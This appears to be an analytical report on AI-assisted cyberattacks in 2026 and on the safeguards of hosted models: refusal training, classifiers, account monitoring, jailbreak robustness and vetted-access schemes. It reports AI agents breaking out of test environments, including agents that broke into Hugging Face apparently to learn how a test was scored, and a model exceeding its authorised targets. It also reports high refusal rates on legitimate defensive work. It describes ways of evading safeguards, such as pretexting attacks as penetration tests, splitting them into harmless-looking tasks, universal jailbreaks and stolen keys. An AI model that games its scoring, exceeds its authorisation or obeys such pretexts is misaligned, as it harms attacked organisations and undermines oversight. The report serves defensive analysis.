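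An attacker who says the job is a penetration test needs no elaborate jailbreak. The Italian attackers automated even this step by using a DeepSeek tool with a plug-in called "Red Team Mode", which gives the model built-in instructions to treat hacking tasks as practice exercises. The 2025 hackers told Claude much the same story, but in that case a provider was monitoring and eventually acted.

Attackers with resold or stolen access use a hosted model under somebody else's name. Greig reported that Amazon found Chinese-linked groups using Artex to steal the keys that customers use to connect to AI models. The groups used the stolen keys to pay for the computing they needed to search for more keys. When a provider bans one of these accounts, it bans the victim of the theft, and the thieves move on to another key.

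Most of the models that attackers used in the autumn were probably weaker than the ones that solved Zero Energy. This partly weakens the pessimistic argument, because the open-weight lag may still be keeping the strongest abilities from most attackers, but it also partly supports it, because attackers have done a lot of damage without those abilities.

### The European Commission breach

The European Commission confirmed on 19 November that hackers had attacked it in October. It had detected the first signs on 22 October. Martin (2026) reported in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the incident an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but did not name the tool. The news site Politico reported that CERT-EU, the cyber response team for the EU's institutions, had identified a link to Artex. The EU had never before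 reported an attack that used an AI tool, according to *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), an Associated Press story in Deccan Chronicle.

The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of the disruption. Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand.

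This looks like delegation, but the public evidence is limited. Nobody has said who the attackers were, how they got in or what the AI did. The Commission had disclosed two other incidents earlier in the year, which officials have not linked to this one, so attackers probably did not need AI to breach it.

### Familiar weaknesses

The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but said that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited was new and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. It thought that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. CISA agrees that the tools don't change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target.

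The difference is in speed, thoroughness and cost. A human intruder who finds a locked door tends to try an easier victim. A framework can try every door, adjust after each failure and carry on all night for very little money. In the NCSC's example, a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between two programs might once have gone unnoticed for years, and an agent can find it in minutes. The FBI says that Artex does well against systems that get less attention than an organisation's main website, such as supplier portals and old services. It also warns, in the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), that these attacks chain together several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a Trump administration executive order requires for AI, as Skinner (2026) explained in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks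 targeting U.S. government*. The FBI is not claiming that the attackers have something smarter than people.)

That should change how defenders rank security flaws. A company that fixes only the flaws rated most severe may leave open a chain of four minor ones. A human attacker might not have had the patience to find that chain.

The second qualification is that the activity is noisy. An agent that tries everything produces bursts of traffic and many failed requests, which monitoring systems can easily detect. Some attackers also left the default labels unchanged, and the FBI tells defenders to look for connections with names such as "artex-auth-pentest". But detection helps only if somebody responds. The FBI points out that alarms may still leave too little time for a coordinated response, and Canadian officials have handled cases in which attackers gained privileged access to cloud systems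 in under three hours. At that speed, an attack on the pump company that began at midnight would be over before anyone came to work.

There are already some exceptions to this reassuring picture. The Italian agency said that its attackers' agents sometimes wrote new malicious code on the spot to evade security tools. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had allegedly used Cairn to discover a zero-day while breaking into universities in Asia (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). One alleged zero-day doesn't overturn what the NCSC and CISA have seen across many incidents, but if such discoveries became common, doing the basics well would prevent fewer attacks. The NCSC also warns that future frameworks may be harder to detect.

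### Whether attacks have increased

On 22 September 2026 Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches. Two months later the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Both can be right, partly because attacks take time to come to light. The FBI dates the first malicious use of Artex to August but published its alert in November, and the Commission took four weeks to announce the attack it had detected.

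Martin's statement also covered attacks in general, while the NCSC's covered only those involving AI. The best evidence that the total has risen too comes from companies that victims call in after a break-in. They told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, according to Greig.

The increase is large, but the figure covers only one month at a handful of companies, which benefit when people worry about hacking, and it includes breaches of every kind. Publicity about AI attacks could also lead more organisations to look for intruders and call for help. Still, the timing is consistent with AI contributing to the increase, and I know of no other explanation that would account for a doubling.

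### Undirected attacks and test breakouts

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of AI's risks, found that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack. According to TechInformed, the reason the report gave was that AI systems could not reliably carry out long sequences of steps without human help. They issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors.

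That explanation is weaker now that GPT-6.2 Astra has succeeded on Zero Energy, and the Italian case suggests that agents can do long stretches of a real intrusion alone. But no public case yet fits the definition of an undirected attack, in which no person chose the victim. Lack of motive may explain this as well as lack of ability does. Thieves want money and spies want particular secrets, and neither gains much by letting a model choose the victim. Attackers who don't care whom they hit have been able to use worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, since the 1980s.

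AI models have broken out of their test environments several times. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and California has since sued the company over it. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta were also involved in breakouts that summer. Martin reported that in most of the summer's breakouts, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

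These breakouts show that capable agents can exploit the same neglected weaknesses on real networks that attackers' agents do. No criminal was involved in any of them, so they are not evidence of how well safeguards stop misuse.

### The NCSC's forecast to 2028

In its annual review, published on 3 November, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, such as power or water supplies. It also judged it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by then (Constantin, 2026, *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028*). On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means roughly 80–90%. The agency named China as the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure.

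The NCSC says in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient and to let them work at greater scale. In its previous forecast, which ran to 2027, it had already predicted more frequent and more intense intrusions, and events in autumn 2026 are consistent with that.

The ransomware forecast is less dramatic than it sounds. Criminals already attack infrastructure with ransomware, so a single case in which AI played a real part in the malware would fulfil it, even if the attack didn't cut the power. The forecast gives little idea of how much worse the damage will be. It will also be hard to check, because investigators often can't tell whether AI was involved.

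### Why the counts mislead

In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks. It gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. These figures end just before the rise it described in November, and they don't show how much AI contributed. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. AI agents use the same methods, so a record that an attacker got in with a stolen password doesn't show whether a person or a model entered it.

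AI-assisted attacks are undercounted for several reasons. Advice from a model leaves almost no trace on the victim's network. An attacker can remove the word "artex" from a tool's traffic in a minute. Some victims never notice the intrusion. Much of the evidence of AI use has come from the providers of hosted models, as it did in 2025, and they can't see what attackers do with models on their own machines. When attackers switch to those models, providers could report less misuse even as misuse grows.

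Other factors lead people to overestimate AI's role in attacks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found that officials had not linked Artex to any of the mid-November outages in Microsoft's services, several banks and American air traffic, but the outages were easy to blame on it because the FBI's alert about Artex had just appeared. Security companies have an incentive to exaggerate the threat because they sell protection against it, and a victim may find it less embarrassing to blame AI than an unpatched server. The phrase "AI-assisted" also covers everything from an agent that ran the whole intrusion to a criminal who had a model correct his English.

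Better detection alone can make attacks appear to surge. Suppose AI agents carry out 100 intrusions every month, and investigators recognise 10 of them. If an agency then publishes a list of signs to look for and investigators recognise 40, the recorded number quadruples although the actual number hasn't changed. The FBI published its list in mid-November, too late to explain a rise that began in September, but the list will complicate any comparison between this autumn and the next. CISA could help by publishing how many incidents it has handled and what the AI did in each, but its spokesperson declined to tell Greig even how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

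## Refusals, classifiers and monitoring on hosted models

Providers of hosted models use several safeguards together because each relies on different evidence, so one can catch an attack that another misses. The model can refuse a request based on its content, classifiers check the exchange as it happens, and account monitoring tracks a customer's activity over days or weeks.

### Refusal training and data filtering

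Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining harmful requests and helping with the rest. They also use other AI models to write jailbreaks, then train the model to resist them. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has also trained its models on simulated hacking jobs based on real customer traffic, so that they learn to avoid dangerous actions as well as dangerous answers.

Refusal training works well when people openly ask for something harmful, such as a program to steal passwords, but badly when the harm isn't visible in the conversation. Listing the machines on a network, fixing a login script and sorting files by value are all ordinary office tasks, but together they can make up most of the work of breaking into a network and stealing data. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign divided their work in this way. The model also can't check users' claims about who they are or who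 owns the target.

In data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it and a jailbreak cannot extract it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey published in August 2026, lists filtering as one of five safeguard practices in current use. The best evidence for filtering comes from biology, where AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but that the effect might not survive fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). That weakness matters less on a hosted model, because the provider decides who may fine-tune it.

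Filtering training data probably helps much less against hacking than against biological threats. A developer can leave out data about dangerous viruses and still have a model that is good at most other things. But the ability to find vulnerabilities depends on the ability to program, and a model that can find a bug to fix it can also find one for an attacker to exploit. Removing collections of malicious code might help a little, though a model with web access could look up much of what was removed.

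### Classifiers

OpenAI's classifiers work in two stages. A fast program checks whether a conversation touches on hacking or biology. If it does, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, identifies what kind of threat the answer poses, if any, and blocks it if the risk is high. For most users, blocked activities include building exploits that chain several flaws together and running large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities.

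With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which monitor the numerical activity inside the model while it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer for a separate check, then either resumes or ends it. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model because the patterns differ.

A classifier can catch an answer even when a jailbreak has stopped the model from refusing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example from biology, in which SecureBio tested an early version of the model with the biological classifiers switched off. The test requests asked for help evading the screening meant to stop people obtaining dangerous biological material. The model rarely refused, although GPT-6 Astra had refused under similar conditions. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused every time. OpenAI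 corrected the model before release, but for a while the classifiers had been compensating for the model's own refusals, which had largely stopped working.

Two layers of safeguards work best together when they fail on different requests. If refusal training misses 10% of attacks, a classifier misses 5%, and their failures are unrelated, only 0.5% of attacks get past both. The failures are usually somewhat related, because an attacker can look for wording that gets past both layers. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to reduce this overlap.

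Classifiers share the main weakness of refusals, since an attack split into small pieces may contain no piece worth blocking. They can also fall behind the model they guard. AISI warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it understands something that a weaker monitor doesn't. OpenAI found that its reasoning monitor for GPT-6 Astra performed about as well in offline tests as the one for GPT-5.5, an earlier model that is much weaker at hacking.

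### Most flags are wrong

Malicious requests are rare, and this limits what even a very good classifier can do. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 security requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Every day it flags 95 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so the share of flags that are right is

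95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

Catching all 100 malicious requests would barely change this, because nearly all the flags are on legitimate requests. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1% helps much more. The classifier then flags about 1,000 legitimate requests, and the share of flags that are malicious rises to about 9%, though most flags are still mistakes.

If the provider blocks everything the classifier flags at the 1% rate, it turns away about 105 legitimate requests for each malicious one. That might be reasonable to stop a complete attack on a power station, but it would be clearly unreasonable to withhold an explanation that anybody can find in a textbook.

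Flags are usually better used to trigger a closer review. Suppose a second, slower check has the same error rates and reads only the 10,094 flagged requests. It would confirm the flags on about 90 of the 95 malicious requests and about 100 of the 9,999 legitimate ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct. The provider would miss about five more malicious requests but clear about 9,900 legitimate ones. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a legitimate request for an exploit may resemble an attack closely enough that both checks flag it.

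People can then review the remaining flags. At five minutes each, the original 10,094 flags would take 841 hours a day, or about 105 full-time reviewers. The 190 left after the second check would take two reviewers. But users won't wait hours for someone to read a request before they get an answer, so human reviewers mostly decide what to do about an account.

### Accounts, bans and reports to authorities

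Several flags on one account are much better evidence of malicious use than one. At the 1% false-flag rate, a legitimate customer who sends 20 requests has about one chance in a thousand of collecting three or more false flags, while somebody who sends 20 plainly malicious requests will almost certainly collect more than three. But real mistakes aren't independent, because a penetration tester who is wrongly flagged once is likely to be flagged again for doing the same work.

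OpenAI reviews accounts that cross certain risk thresholds, first by machine and in some cases by hand, looking for patterns such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. It may then monitor the account more closely, restrict what it can do, suspend or ban it, or suggest that the user apply for vetted access. GPT-6 Astra also has a stricter setting for accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, which makes it refuse most of the dual-use requests it would normally accept. OpenAI's monitors assess these users' activity across more than one conversation.

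Monitoring is the safeguard best placed to catch an attack split into harmless-looking tasks because it can link those tasks, but only if the provider can see them. OpenAI's threat analysis takes into account users who spread permissible steps across several sessions, accounts, products and tools. However, a provider can't see the steps an attacker carries out with another company's model.

Some customers build the model into their own products, so thousands of people may reach it through one account. OpenAI lets these customers attach an identifier to each end user's traffic. Without that identifier, banning one criminal could cut off everyone else who uses the product.

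Account monitoring is also slow because a pattern of activity takes time to form. Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign this way only after the first break-in, and an intrusion that takes under three hours leaves little time for review.

A ban removes an attacker's account, but a replacement may be cheap or stolen. A report to the authorities can do more, because they can warn victims, seize equipment and sometimes arrest people. Anthropic involved the authorities in 2025. OpenAI's list of enforcement steps for GPT-6 Astra ends with bans and gives no figures for reports to police, so outsiders can't tell how often a banned attacker faces more than a ban.

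### Why hacking is harder to guard against than biological weapons

Very few people have a good reason to ask how to make a biological virus more dangerous, and many of those who do work for institutions that a provider can check, whereas millions of programmers and administrators have a good reason to ask about vulnerabilities.

The usefulness of a classifier's flags depends heavily on the volume of legitimate requests. If the provider in the earlier example received only 10,000 requests a day on the subject, including the same 100 malicious ones, the same classifier would wrongly flag 99 legitimate requests, and 95 of its 194 flags (49%) would be right. Its error rates would be the same as before, but it would now be practical for the provider to act on the flags.

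Intent is also harder to judge in requests about hacking than in requests about biology. A request for help making a deadly pathogen spread more easily is alarming no matter who sends it, but a defender and a thief may ask for an exploit in identical words.

A single leaked answer can also be more useful to an attacker in hacking than in biology. OpenAI worries less about one leaked biological answer because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps of laboratory work. Someone with a working exploit can copy it and use it against unpatched machines the same day.

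Test results fit this explanation. AISI found it much easier to jailbreak models for other kinds of misuse than for biological misuse, and suggested that providers can more easily defend subjects with fewer harmless uses. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra's own refusals a safety score of 0.998 out of 1 on the most severe biological requests, and the model avoided needless refusals on 97.8% of harmless ones. No comparable pair of figures exists for the requests that matter most in hacking, because people often make the same request for harmful and harmless purposes.

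### How much effort the safeguards withstand

Testers known as red-teamers measure how robust safeguards are by attacking them. Their main goal is to find a universal jailbreak, which works on many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. By December 2025, AISI had found one for every system it had tested. The answers AISI extracted with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

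Jailbreaking leading models was getting harder, at least in biology. AISI compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness in the older model. The newer one took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. But the comparison covers only one pair of models in one of the best-defended subjects, and basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some other recent systems.

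Safeguards on hacking were still weak in the spring of 2026. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. It also worked over long exchanges where the model acted as an agent.

OpenAI has since made its models much more resistant to jailbreaks. It tests them on a fixed set that other AI models wrote, with the classifiers switched off so that the test measures only the models' own refusals.

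| Model | Share of cyber jailbreaks refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |

The comparison somewhat favors GPT-6 Astra, because the attacking models designed these prompts to beat earlier GPT models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had excluded from training, so the model had not simply learned that attacker's patterns. Cyber was still GPT-6 Astra's weakest category, while it refused 98.2% of the jailbreaks for severe biological requests.

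Even with a refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker who keeps trying may succeed. If an attacker tried ten different jailbreaks from such a set and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, there would be a 59% chance that at least one worked. The attacker would still have to get past the classifiers, and ten suspicious attempts might draw attention to the account.

OpenAI also attacked the whole system, including its classifiers. One part of its automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips just to run the model under attack. The automated attackers could read GPT-6 Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't see. The searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

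Four private firms then looked for jailbreaks, using more access than ordinary customers have, including feedback on which layer had blocked them. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to make the model give prohibited help and leave it capable enough for that help to be useful, which the firms checked on ExploitBench. This is a sensible test for the most serious jailbreaks, but it could miss a minor one that supplies the single step an attacker lacks. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind.

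FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either that would cost less than about $14,000. An attacker could break Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

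A month before FAR.AI published its report, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported a jailbreak of one of the two strongest performers. Both reports can be right, because a jailbreak need not be universal and Anthropic had time to respond in between. A robustness score measures only how a model held up against one set of attacks at one time.

Even $14,000 is not much for a ransomware group, and it is far less than a single zero-day used to cost. That sum would deter a bored teenager, but it would deter a criminal business only if the provider found and closed the jailbreak before the business recouped the money. The gap between the models also matters, because attackers can use whichever capable model is cheapest to jailbreak.

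The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, found that its members' safety frameworks mostly aim to stop AI from giving low-skilled people abilities they lack, and generally set no thresholds for skilled, well-funded groups such as state hackers. Those groups are the attackers most able to put in seven hours of expert work.

### What wrongful refusals cost defenders

Safeguards block defenders in two ways. A classifier may wrongly flag harmless work as an attack, or the provider may decide to block a whole kind of request because it can't tell who is asking. The defender loses the same help either way, but better classifiers fix only the first problem.

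Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders had been meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra in its default setting completed only 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a flaw is exploitable), down from 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards, rather than a lack of skill, caused the low rate, since GPT-6 Astra completed 92% of the tasks for users with vetted access.

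Most of those refusals were deliberate, but they still matter to a defender who has 300 reported flaws, has time to fix 20, and needs to know which ones an attacker could use. In the default setting, GPT-6 Astra also completed just 7.4% of red-teaming tasks, in which a defender attacks a system, with permission, to see how well it holds up.

Safeguards against hacking can also disrupt work unrelated to security. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones with no obvious connection to hacking. It said it expected "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch.

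Independent tests in biology show the same trade-off between letting harmful requests through and refusing harmless ones. SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The added safety may well justify the extra wrongful refusals in biology, where harmless requests close to the boundary are fairly rare, but a similar rise in security work would affect far more people.

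Account monitoring can hinder the penetration testers whom defenders rely on, because their routine work includes many of the patterns that mark an account as risky. Once OpenAI rates a tester's account as higher-risk, the model refuses even more of their work. The tester can then apply for vetted access, give up, or switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

### Whether safeguards have kept up with capability

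Safeguards don't improve automatically as models become more capable. AISI compared models' general ability with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relationship. Ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The developer's effort on defences seemed to matter far more.

Measured by the expert effort needed to break them, safeguards against biological misuse improved faster than models' hacking ability for a time. That effort rose about fortyfold in six months. The length of cyber task a model could complete would have grown by a factor of only 1.7 over six months, based on the eight-month doubling time AISI was then reporting. However, the two scales measure different things, and AISI published no matching pair of tests for cyber safeguards.

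For hacking, the best comparison is between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. From the first to the second, the share of cyber jailbreaks that got past the model's own refusals fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%, while the number of FrontierCyber challenges solved grew from 34 to 86, about two and a half times as many. By these two measures, safeguards improved faster than capability.

But a provider that wants to hold misuse steady has to consider what each success is worth:

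harm through the model = attempts × share that succeed × damage per success.

If the share of attempts that succeed falls fivefold, total harm falls only if the number of attempts multiplied by the damage per success rises less than fivefold. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. An attacker who gets past GPT-6 Astra's safeguards therefore gains a capability that a jailbreak of the older model would not be expected to provide. Nobody has measured how much extra damage this could do, so the fivefold improvement doesn't show whether the hosted model is safer overall.

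The improvement has not been steady either. The refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had to adjust how both GPT-6.2 models handled high-risk requests after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Capability rose in the same release, with GPT-6.2 Astra solving Zero Energy in about a third of its predecessor's time. Developers now have only weeks to find safeguard problems. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, reported the missing refusals four days later and had a corrected version by 6 November, eleven days before the public release.

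## Restricting the strongest capabilities to vetted users

When a provider can't tell from a request whether a defender or a thief sent it, the provider can judge the customer instead. Under vetted access, it approves customers in advance and answers requests from them that it would refuse from anyone else.

Suppose 1,000 people want working exploits from a model, 980 of them defenders and 20 criminals. If the provider answers everyone, it helps the 20 criminals, and if it refuses everyone, it fails the 980 defenders. If it instead vets users, and 90% of the defenders and 5% of the criminals pass, it lets in 882 defenders and one criminal. But it also turns away 98 defenders, and the criminal who passes now has a model that refuses very little. Vetting is worthwhile if those 98 defenders can manage without the model and the provider can still catch the criminal.

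### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners that would get the model for defensive work, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, to scan their own code and open-source software.

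Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to publish within 90 days what it had learned.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access.

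A week later, Anthropic released two successors, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 mostly for vetted organisations, DW reported. It soon suspended both temporarily because of a US government order. In August it gave more defenders access to Mythos 5's security abilities, partly through security companies' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

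The biggest change came on 6 October, when Anthropic replaced its hand-picked list with a scheme that anyone can apply to. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Existing Glasswing members moved to the highest tier.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
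| Red Team | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Attacking critical systems, such as power grids, with permission | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team applicants must attest that they run background checks on staff, use company-controlled devices and limit outgoing network traffic. They must also provide evidence that they do red-team work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier with the US government. Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier.

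Within six months, access to a Mythos model went from about 50 chosen organisations to any bug hunter with a passport, a paid account and a plausible description of their work. These bug hunters get fewer refusals on defensive tasks but are not allowed to build attack tools.

### Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI split its vetted-access scheme into two tiers in August 2026. One, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on some general-purpose models for defensive work. The other, Daybreak Red, covers penetration testing and exploit development, and adds access to models that OpenAI trained specifically for security.

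Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to have a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key, a small device that keeps a thief from getting in with a stolen password alone. Red is for approved businesses, which face stronger verification. After approval in either tier, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. Customers may not resell access or pass it on to their own users.

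The Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and even GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers. Until it does, most vetted defenders have to choose between the strongest model and one that will help with their harder requests.

GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra for authorised vulnerability research. When OpenAI released it on 5 November, Red customers needed separate approval to use it, and requests sent through OpenAI's programming interface had to come from approved networks by default. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks and to create a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure.

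OpenAI reports that on RemoteExploitBench, a set of exploit tasks, GPT-6 Astra refused every task for a user with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. Most of that difference probably comes from what the models are allowed to do rather than their skill. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks, but Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Astra could therefore probably do much of the work it refuses to do for Blue customers.

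OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised. In a test that surrounded a hard task with easily hacked bait, the model went beyond authorised targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI saw no violations when it added safety instructions.

### The case for a head start

Vetting makes the most sense for companies whose software is widely used. If a browser maker finds and fixes a flaw before attackers know about it, hundreds of millions of people get the fix without using an AI model themselves. A thousand ordinary companies with the same access could mostly protect only themselves. Anthropic therefore chose its partners by how many people an attack on their code could harm.

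The partners used Mythos Preview for more than finding flaws. Scientific American reported that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare ran it on critical live code, where it combined minor bugs and wrote demonstration attacks to test whether the bugs could be exploited. A model with ordinary safeguards would probably have refused some of this work.

Anthropic also said in June that a general release of a model this strong would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Vetting let it offer the model to some users while it worked on those safeguards.

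The size of the head start depended on the skill. That spring the publicly available GPT-5.5 was about level with Mythos Preview on AISI's expert puzzles but far behind it on ExploitBench. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Its partners therefore had a lead at turning flaws into attacks, though probably one of months rather than years.

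Some observers suspected that the limited release was marketing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared it to 2019, when OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 for fear of disinformation, only for its successors to prove popular with the public. The comparison is a fair warning about hype, but it doesn't fit the evidence very well. The fears about GPT-2 were mostly predictions, whereas software makers had already confirmed and patched flaws that Mythos Preview found.

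### Saxe's case against restriction

A more serious objection is that vetting keeps out the wrong people. Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argued on 1 July that companies should make their strongest hosted models widely available, then monitor for abuse and respond quickly. His case against restricting them rests on three premises:

1. Attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on hosted models, because dedicated teams would spot and block them.
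2. Attackers already have powerful open-weight models, which are only months behind and which they can retrain to be better at attacking.
3. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they have more to gain from wide access and more to lose from restrictions.

The evidence is mixed on whether attackers avoid hosted models. In the copies of Artex that the FBI examined, Chinese models were the most common, as Saxe would expect. But the spies in the 2025 campaign used Claude for most of their work, and thieves have stolen keys to hosted models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes further misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, all of which Anthropic was monitoring. Evidently some attackers will risk a ban, especially if they can get another account.

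Those who do stay away may also be doing so because of the safeguards. This reply is weaker against Saxe than it first appears, because he would keep the monitoring and remove only the restriction on access. But his plan depends on fast monitoring. In 2025 Anthropic took ten days to work out the extent of one campaign, while some intrusions with Artex took less than three hours.

Restricting stronger models could still help, even though it is well established that attackers have capable open-weight ones. The NCSC expects open models to reach the level of AISI's December results only during 2027. Until then, a criminal with an open model can do a lot of damage but probably can't match GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The availability of open models supports Saxe's conclusion only if the extra ability of stronger ones makes little difference to attackers. He offers some evidence for this, pointing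 out that a skilled team can already break into any organisation it wants by traditional means, but most criminals don't belong to a skilled team.

The claim about defenders is his strongest. In June Anthropic itself thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Project Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most one for every thousand in that estimate. Refusals have a large effect on users without vetted access. For example, GPT-6 Astra completed only 2.4% of proof-of-concept tasks in its default setting.

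Access has become much broader since Saxe wrote. A two-day identity check is a small burden for a working security team, and it tells the provider whom to act against if something goes wrong. His argument is stronger against the early Glasswing list and the present limits on Daybreak Blue than against vetting in general.

Events have also weakened Saxe's assurance that "the sky is not falling", which he wrote before the first recorded misuse of Artex and before incident responders reported a sharp rise in breaches. He could fairly answer that cheap open models drove much of the autumn's AI-assisted hacking, and that restricting access to hosted models would not have prevented it.

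### Defenders who struggle to get in

Volunteers maintain much of the software that large companies depend on. Both Anthropic and OpenAI accept individual volunteers for vetted access, and in August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers. But maintainers who work under a pseudonym have to give the provider their real name. Neither company takes applications from individuals for its exploit-writing tier, so a volunteer who wants to test a fix against a full attack may have to ask someone else to build it.

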